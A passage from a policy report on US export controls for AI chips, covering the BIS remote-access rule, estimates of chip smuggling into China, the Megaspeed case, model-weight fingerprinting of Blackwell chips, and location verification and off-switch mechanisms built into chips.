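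A cloud company can use billing records alone to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. Electricity use and network traffic give some clues about the kind of work. Training a large model keeps many chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, while demand for a finished model tends to rise and fall with its users' daily routines. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could use such signs to recognise large training runs without reading the customer's code or data, though the methods need more work and a customer might disguise the pattern.

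The company could not tell from these signs whether the model designs vaccines or pathogens. To find out, it would need access to the model or the training data, or a technical method that lets the customer prove facts about its work without revealing the rest. Such methods are still at the research stage.

### Two licence requirements

BIS issued the remote-access rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted. The rule contains two licence requirements, one based on who uses a data centre and the other on which country the data centre is in.

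The first is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, which applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case.

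The limit covers one data centre or several "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If an operator gives a Chinese company access to 400 H100s in Johor and 400 more in Jakarta through such a network, the two sites together exceed the limit, though neither would alone.

The section also covers indirect access through a customer from a permitted country. A French laboratory might therefore bring a Malaysian data centre under the rule by renting chips there and selling its model to a Chinese bank. The cloud company can count the chips the laboratory rents, but it can learn about the bank only by asking.

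A data centre may go over the limit if it provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify.

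This exemption would let a Chinese video company rent 5,000 chips to choose which clips people see, but not use them at night to train a chatbot. Since the same chips can do both jobs, the exemption depends on what the customer computes, which is much harder for a cloud company to establish than how many chips the customer has.

Data centres that already supplied restricted companies with a "significant volume" of computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman consider it reasonable to assume that anything above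 12,000,000 TPP qualifies.

The second requirement covers shipments of AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the effect on US security, how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). To use the exemption for US-headquartered companies, the exporter must send BIS monthly reports on the chips and the parties. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

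That exemption does not apply to § 744.24. An American cloud company can receive chips in Singapore without the country licence, but the shipment needs a licence under § 744.24 if the exporter knows the company will rent 758 H100s there to a Chinese chatbot developer.

### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has 15,832 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore give restricted companies access to 757 H100s without crossing the limit, and the 758th takes it over. For a chip of 36,000 TPP, roughly that of Nvidia's newer B200:

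12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3

Here it takes 334 chips to exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that four of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks stay under it and a fifth would put the total over.

The new threshold is small compared with the largest training clusters, which had passed 100,000 chips by the end of 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s. WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low" and expects it to catch more companies. However, the older limit applied to chips shipped to a customer, while the new one applies to the computing power a data centre makes available to restricted companies.

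TPP also measures speed rather than total computation. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one day is over the limit, while one that rents 757 for a year is under it, even though the second can do about 345 times as much computing. BIS chose a limit that an operator can check before signing a contract. A limit on total computation would match the risk from training more closely, but the operator would have to add up each customer's use over months.

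### A data centre that changes its customers

Suppose a Japanese company buys 5,000 H100s in December 2026 and rents them to universities. The seller checks the customer list and ships without a licence. In 2028 the universities switch to newer chips, and the company offers 2,000 of the H100s to a Chinese online retailer that wants to run a chatbot.

Although the chips stay in the same racks and the same company operates them, BIS treats the change to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already covers. The 2,000 chips total 31.7 million TPP, so the company needs a licence before the retailer can use them. WilmerHale explains that whoever holds or is responsible for the hardware must get the licence, even if they had no part in importing it.

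The chip seller has probably broken no rule. Its liability depends on what it knew when it made the sale, provided it gave the buyer the required notice about later changes of use. But if the Japanese company orders more chips, the seller may by then know about the Chinese tenant, and the new shipment could need a licence.

Without a licence, the Japanese company could rent 757 chips to the retailer and leave the other 1,243 idle. At the hypothetical rent of $3 per chip per hour, it would lose about $33 million a year on the idle chips. It might be tempted to rent out all 2,000 without telling BIS, because BIS would find out only if a supplier, a competitor or an employee reported it.

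BIS's main threat against a foreign operator is to cut off its future chips. This should work well on a company waiting for Nvidia's next generation, but much less well on one winding down an old data centre. When demand is weak, operators have empty racks and less need for new chips, so the threat is likely to be least effective when they are most tempted to take a restricted tenant.

### A customer just below the limit

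A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s could still do a good deal with them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, reported that the full training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in TPP but have slower connections. On 757 chips the same run would take:

2,788,000 ÷ 757 = 3,683 hours, or about 153 days

The figure excludes experiments before the final run, and V3 is no longer close to the best models. But V3 drew worldwide attention when it came out, and a customer could repeat its training in five months without crossing the threshold.

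Whether the rental is lawful also depends on the rest of the data centre. BIS says an older rule, § 744.23, already requires a licence when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The table applies both tests to one Chinese customer, assuming the data centre has no other restricted customers and contains only H100 chips.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the customer rents | More than 12,000,000 TPP? | More than half the computing power? |
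|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 757 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 757 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes | Yes |

Only the first arrangement avoids both tests, so a restricted customer does better as a small tenant in a big data centre, where it may also attract less attention.

WilmerHale interpret the rule as counting all the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think the rule does not make clear whether customers are counted together. An operator with several Chinese customers would be unwise to assume that each is counted separately.

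The customer could also rent 757 chips from each of four unconnected cloud companies, for a total of 3,028. Each company would see only an order below the threshold. Training a single model across four sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data, but the customer could easily run copies of a finished model or separate experiments on them. If the customer connected the sites with its own software, they might legally count as linked data centres, but the four companies might not know.

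Cloud companies have an obvious reason to offer packages of 757 chips, much as Nvidia designed chips to stay within earlier limits. BIS kept one way to respond, which is to inform a company that particular shipments need a licence because the risk of restricted use is unacceptable, but it has to find the arrangement first.

### Does BIS have the authority?

For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. It published this view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned, in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends data and receives results, while the chip stays where it is.

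The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export rules, gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The case for § 744.24 is that it still regulates chips, not services. An exporter needs a licence to send chips to certain kinds of data centre, just as it might need one to send an ordinary machine tool to a missile factory. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of its ban on supplying these companies directly.

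This argument looks strong for a new shipment, but it is weaker for a chip that arrived years ago, when only the person logging in has changed. BIS can point to its regulations, which define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user and don't mention movement. But if a new cloud customer is a new "end user" of the chip, it is hard to see why BIS advised for more than a decade that such services were outside its rules.

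WilmerHale add that BIS had itself urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. This is at most weak evidence that BIS lacks the power already, since an agency can ask for a clearer statute without conceding that. A data centre would also find it harder to test the point in court because the 2018 statute exempts export control decisions from the general law under which companies usually challenge US agencies.

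BIS's claim about the past may be more contentious. In October 2023 it banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words as having covered data centres whose main remote user was Chinese, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. On that reading, an operator that has rented 60 per cent of its chips to a Chinese company since 2024 may have been part of a violation, even if its lawyer advised in writing that it could rent them.

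Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. National Law Review notes that the 2023 text never expressly mentioned renting, and that in 2025 BIS dropped restrictions on AI models that would have limited China's access to such services. A company could reasonably have concluded that renting was allowed. That would not necessarily save it from a civil fine, but it should make a criminal case for wilful violation difficult.

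The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment where the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. The department could then regulate the rental itself, without having to describe a new customer as a transfer of the chip.

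The bill had not become law by the time the rule came out. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three other measures on chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, so Congress may legislate on remote access without passing the bill written for it. A new law would give future controls a stronger legal basis, but probably wouldn't settle what the 2023 rule meant.

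### Effects on overseas data centres

Operators that built for Chinese demand must get a licence, bring those customers below the size limit or find other customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn of interrupted services and lost revenue, and note that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to the information it now needs about its customers' customers. Katten include the companies that finance data centres among those affected. If a lender counted on ten years of rent from a Chinese tenant, that rent may now depend on a licence.

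While computing power is scarce, many of these operators can probably find other tenants, perhaps at a lower rent. Nvidia should also lose little until the shortage ends. Its losses after that depend on how much of the region's demand came from Chinese customers.

The exemption for American companies may shift Nvidia's sales towards the large customers that design their own chips and away from the smaller ones it has been cultivating. In the five countries, a local neocloud must wait for BIS to approve each shipment, while an American cloud company operating there only needs its supplier to file monthly reports. Some business will presumably move to the American company as a result. The American companies could lose this advantage, however, because President Trump has talked of restricting data centres that US companies run abroad.

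Governments in the region have a reason to cooperate, since the Bureau of Industry and Security will consider their export controls when it decides on licences. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Malaysia had already announced in July 2025, before the rule, that exports of American AI chips would need a permit. But the permits cover chips that leave the country, so they don't apply to chips that are rented out while staying in Malaysia.

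The rule creates a problem for Chinese companies, partly because their own regulators had wanted them to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland. Renting was another way to compute abroad, but above 12,000,000 TPP at any one data centre it now also requires an American licence. The companies can spread their work over several providers, use more Chinese chips, or rent inside the United States, where the rule does not apply. The Remote Access Security Act might end that last option if Congress passed it.

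When buying and renting chips are both restricted, smuggling is the remaining option. National Law Review suggests there was little reason to divert chips to China while renting them out in a neighboring country seemed lawful. If renting did replace some smuggling, limits on renting make smuggled chips more valuable.

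## Diversion of chips and what it shows about the seller's incentives

Most resale and renting of AI chips is lawful. A Chinese laboratory that rented a small part of a Malaysian data centre before 19 November 2026 broke no rule. A German company that sells its old H100s to a French one breaks no rule either, but sending those chips on to Shenzhen without a licence would be diversion, because the law does not allow them to go there. Diversion is a concept from controls aimed at rival states, not from controls on dangerous use in general.

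### Who earns the price gap

A ban makes chips scarcer in China than elsewhere, so buyers there will pay more for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, puts the resale price at one and a half to two times what the server maker charged. Suppose the invented order of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each goes to a front company, and the chips sell in China for $45,000:

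Intermediaries gain: 1,000 × ($45,000 − $30,000) = $15 million, less their costs

Seller with spare chips gains: $22.5 million

Sold-out seller gains: $3 million more than the next buyer would have brought in

The seller books revenue at its usual price when it delivers the chips. If they are sent on to China a month later, its accounts don't change and it receives none of the premium. The front company is a good customer by normal commercial standards, because it orders a lot, can afford the full price and doesn't plan to design its own chips.

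The size of the price gap between smuggled and legal chips is uncertain. In two deals on Epoch AI's list, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. But in a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist interpret press reports on 2024 as showing that smuggled chips did not cost much more than legal ones in the United States (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). A narrow gap would mean smaller profits for intermediaries and would suggest that smuggled chips were easy to get.

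Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". This is believable when the company is sold out, because it then gains little from any one diverted order. Grunewald and Fist also pointed out that widespread smuggling could lead BIS to extend its restrictions to the countries the chips pass through. BIS did so in November 2026, when it required licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. But no single order decides whether BIS acts. A salesperson who turns away a questionable buyer loses the sale now, while the benefit is spread over the whole company and may never arrive.

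### Estimates of the scale

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled AI chips into China that year. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips.

The researchers had no count of smuggled chips, so they multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips by the number of chips each might sell in a year, using figures from investigative journalism. They combined this with an estimate for another smuggling route. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They acknowledged that some listings were probably fake, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

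Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. For chips leaving the lawful supply chain, it collected allegations from indictments and the press, discounted them for error, and scaled them up to account for undiscovered cases. For chips on sale in China, it adapted the CNAS method. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, had made an estimate by projecting the CNAS figure forward.

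| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumed about 25 per cent, with anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A simplified version of the sum shows how much depends on that guess. If 130,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases really reached China:

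At 25 per cent detection: 130,000 ÷ 0.25 = 520,000

At 10 per cent: 130,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1.3 million

At 80 per cent: 130,000 ÷ 0.80 = 162,500

The known cases also provide limited evidence. Two of them, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, and both were unproven when Epoch AI published it. The agreement between the three estimates adds little support because the later two draw on the first.

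Other evidence comes from sales records and customs data. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) reports a July 2025 Financial Times estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The estimate drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains banned chips, so Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

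Chips were almost certainly smuggled into China on a large scale in 2024 and 2025, though the total could easily be half or double the central estimate. At that estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. Smuggling can therefore defeat much of the purpose of the control even when it accounts for very little of the seller's sales.

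### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

In a study published on 12 November 2026, Will DePue looked for evidence of the hardware in the models themselves. DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, analysed models whose developers had published their weights.

Before training starts, a program fills the model with random numbers generated from a single starting value, called a seed. The chip splits this job among its processing units, so where each number lands depends on how many units it has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, and its newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched for the combination of seed and chip that would reproduce these nearly unchanged numbers.

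Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a physical Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, which the Blackwell chip failed to do. The method also correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

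This is strong evidence about which chips created the starting values but weaker evidence about which chips did the training, because a developer could create a model on one machine and train it on another. Specially configured AMD chips could also reproduce the pattern, though DePue ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models. His estimate that the five largest training runs needed around 12,000 Blackwell chips depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the weights. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

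The study cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from a rented one. Mahadik's *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* notes that Chinese companies were known to use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, to which Nvidia was allowed to ship Blackwell. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia. That would be diversion, but the official did not explain how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and US officials have published no technical evidence for such claims.

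### Prosecutions

In the largest US prosecution for chip smuggling, the Justice Department accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did.

A smaller case has produced a conviction. In December 2025 the department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that it said had tried to send at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* reports that the owner of a Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty and that the authorities detained two other men. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* adds that the government seized more than $50 million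 in Nvidia products and cash. Epoch AI cites the plea deal as its source for 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. At $30,000 each, these would be worth about $53 million, a third of the announced amount.

In November 2026 police arrested a California man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Singapore had arrested three people the year before over servers worth $390 million.

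Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia in any of these cases. The Justice Department has sent the company subpoenas, but a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not regard it as a target, KIOS reports. This is some evidence against deliberate wrongdoing, but not much evidence about how hard Nvidia looked for diversion, since prosecutors generally need proof that a defendant knew about it.

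The government itself has few resources to look for diverted chips. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases exceeded that budget.

### Megaspeed, 2023 to 2026

The Megaspeed case is the best-documented test of what Nvidia knew about a large customer. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it diverted any chips.

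Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. By mid-2024 it had committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year, according to *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov's account of a New York Times investigation.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring found signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. These dates come from a joint statement by the two departments, which Business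 Today summarises in *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang in the statement.

The New York Times published its allegations in October 2025. The next month Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. This does not necessarily contradict the June decision, because a company can drop a customer as a precaution without having found anything. But the public learned of that decision only a year later, from the government's statement. Investors might well have understood the interview differently had they known.

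Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but news reports dispute that the chips stopped then. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments, from Nvidia itself or through other companies, for eight months after the decision. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has argued it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed, which is hard to reconcile with a complete halt unless the permission concerned earlier orders.

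Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites had accounted for about 86,000. Epoch AI bases its entry for Megaspeed on the gap of about 50,000, though its model allows that none were diverted. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a site. If the inspectors came before Megaspeed installed the November deliveries, those alone would explain about a third of the gap.

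Jensen Huang answered House members' questions in private on 1 December 2026. Lawmakers said that when they asked how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and how it had checked the company, he repeatedly said he did not know or recall, according to Business Today's *Nvidia legal chief says Jensen Huang weighed China role for Alice Huang*. By their account, he also said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance, and Teter denied this the next day. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge".

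At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang no longer said there was no evidence of smuggling. His prepared *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes technology that Nvidia had built to detect it and concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He said he still believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether chips had been reaching China when he denied it in 2025. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

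Nvidia's beliefs about Megaspeed depended partly on what the company tried to find out. Huang also testified that he could not recall when he heard of the June 2025 decision, which he said Teter had made. If the lawmakers' account of the private session is accurate, Huang is not well placed to vouch for what others at Nvidia believed about Megaspeed.

### Unable to see, or little reason to look?

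Chip designers' inability to see smaller trades explains much of their failure to stop them. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips online, many of them selling a few dozen a month. A designer can hardly track a chip that has changed hands several times. Even inspections can fail. The Information traced an order for 2,400 H100s that was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff, yet the chips later went to China.

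Megaspeed is different because it reportedly bought at least some of its billions of dollars' worth of hardware directly from Nvidia, whose staff had visited its sites and counted the servers. Nvidia could have compared that count with its own sales without any new technology, though it may not have known everything that server makers delivered. Journalists working from trade records found a gap of 50,000.

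The timing also points towards a weak incentive. Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", so at least five months passed before Nvidia stopped selling to it. Nvidia stopped within weeks of the Commerce Department's request for records. It may have learned something new from the request, but the sequence also fits Nvidia acting once the government was watching more closely. Grunewald and Fist had argued that same June that export law rewards sellers for not asking questions.

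A seller's inability to track its chips and its weak incentive to do so also reinforce each other. How much it can track depends on how many investigators it hires, what it demands from distributors and what it builds into its products, and it has little commercial reason to spend money on any of these. After the scandal broke in November 2026, Nvidia began requiring customers to use software that tracks its chips. It could probably have required at least some of this earlier.

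Nvidia probably could not have seen most small-scale diversion, but it could have looked much harder at Megaspeed. Megaspeed is an unusual customer, though, so its case may not show how Nvidia treats others.

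## Location checks and other controls built into the chip

Nvidia's staff counted Megaspeed's servers by visiting its sites, but a count like that is reliable only for the day of the visit. If chips could respond to a signal in a way that revealed their approximate location, someone could repeat the count remotely every day.

This kind of location verification only reports where a chip is. In public debate, people often confuse it with limits on what a chip can do, such as how many other chips it can work with, and with ways of switching the chip off. Reporting a location requires no control over the chip, so an objection to remote shutdown does not necessarily apply to location checks.

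### Timing a signed reply

The most promising way to check a chip's location is to time a signal to the chip and back, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

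Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 1 millisecond places the chip within 100 km of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. An accomplice in Johor could forward the random number to Shenzhen, but the signed reply would still arrive too late. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key from the chip and put it in a device in Johor.

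The method gives only the chip's maximum distance from a landmark. Cables take detours, network equipment delays traffic and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that distance, so a slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip. This imprecision matters most near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a chip that replied to a landmark there after 2 milliseconds could be in China.

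Some verifiers might assume that signals travel at the slower speed typical of internet traffic, because this makes the circle smaller. IAPS warns that a smuggler could then use dark fibre, a cable free of other traffic, to reply faster than expected and make a distant chip look close. Assuming the full speed of light in fibre removes most of this risk but makes the circle larger.

IAPS estimates that delay methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, and GPS to between 3 and 100 metres. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, and equipment costing about $200 can feed it false signals. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite signals also often can't get through data centre walls. For export controls, knowing that a chip is not in China is usually enough. IAPS considers this narrower task ready to attempt but sees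 unresolved problems in locating any chip anywhere.

### What a location leaves out

A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check based on reply times would give the same result in both cases. Limits on rented use therefore still depend on the cloud company's customer records. Location checks do even less against dangerous use in general, since a reckless laboratory can keep its chips where it said they would be.

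A smuggler can also simply disconnect the chip, so that the landmark gets no reply. Silence is not proof of diversion, because chips break, wait in storage or run in data centres that have no internet connection for security reasons. It can still tell inspectors where to look. Suppose there are 1 million registered chips abroad, of which smugglers have diverted 20,000 and disconnected them all, and 3 per cent of the other 980,000 are silent for innocent reasons:

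Chance that any given chip is diverted: 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2 per cent

Chance that a silent chip is diverted: 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 29,400) = 40 per cent

An inspector who follows up silent chips is then twenty times as likely to find a diverted one as an inspector who picks chips at random. That would greatly help BIS, which is short of inspectors. The odds would be better still if a whole order went silent in the same week.

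Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar view in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compares several methods and favours signal-delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Inspections alone become too expensive as the number of chips grows. The researchers expected such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thought its "significant shortcomings" had received too little attention.

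Somebody also has to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET recommends giving this job to a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. It wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a seller that ran them would be checking on its own customers.

### Limits and off-switches

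*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses functions that would verify how a cluster is put together and, where the law allowed it, cap the number of chips that can connect. In principle, such a cap could work against dangerous use in general, stopping an unauthorised training run in Boston as well as one in Shenzhen.

It is hard to know where to set the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s despite their slower connections. A cap on connections would also do little about finished models that run on a few dozen chips. IAPS mentions the milder option of slowing a chip's connections while its location is in doubt and restoring them once the owner has explained.

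A kill switch disables a chip when someone sends it an order to stop, but a smuggler can block the order by keeping the chip offline. With an expiring licence, the chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new permit, so a chip kept offline eventually stops too. IAPS also describes region locking, which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. Printer companies already restrict ink cartridges to particular regions in a similar way.

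Mistakes do much more harm with an off-switch than with a location check. A false location alarm wastes an inspector's visit. If a faulty licence server stopped 100,000 rented chips for a day, their owners would lose $7.2 million at an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, and their customers' services would fail. A thief who stole the keys for issuing licences could unlock smuggled chips, and anyone who gained control of a kill switch could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computing.

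### Fleet Intelligence

In 2025 Nvidia publicly claimed that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. That December, Reuters reported that the company had built software that could track them at least roughly. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the software estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

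Nvidia presented the software mainly as a maintenance tool. That month it announced an optional service that customers could install to monitor power use, overheating and faults. A dashboard would show a customer's chips, grouped into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location where the customer had enrolled them. The service could read data but not change how a chip worked. Nvidia also said in the announcement that its GPUs had no tracking technology in the hardware, no kill switches and no backdoors (hidden ways into a system).

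The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. According to Nvidia's technical description, the customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. The agent collects data on the chips and the network and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Anyone can read the agent's source code to see what it collects.

The agent also helps to check that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it, a process called attestation. It collects measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it.

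Attestation shows which chip replied and what state it is in, but not where it is. A delay check needs the same kind of signature, plus a landmark server at a known location to time the reply. Nvidia's technical description includes no such timing, so it is unclear whether the product uses the method the official described to Reuters. If the location comes only from the customer's enrolment, it is little more reliable than an address the customer writes on a form.

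Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This limit may come from the product rather than the older hardware, because researchers have already demonstrated a delay check on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

An optional tool was never going to catch many smugglers. Operators could decline to take part, as Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

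### What a check costs the seller
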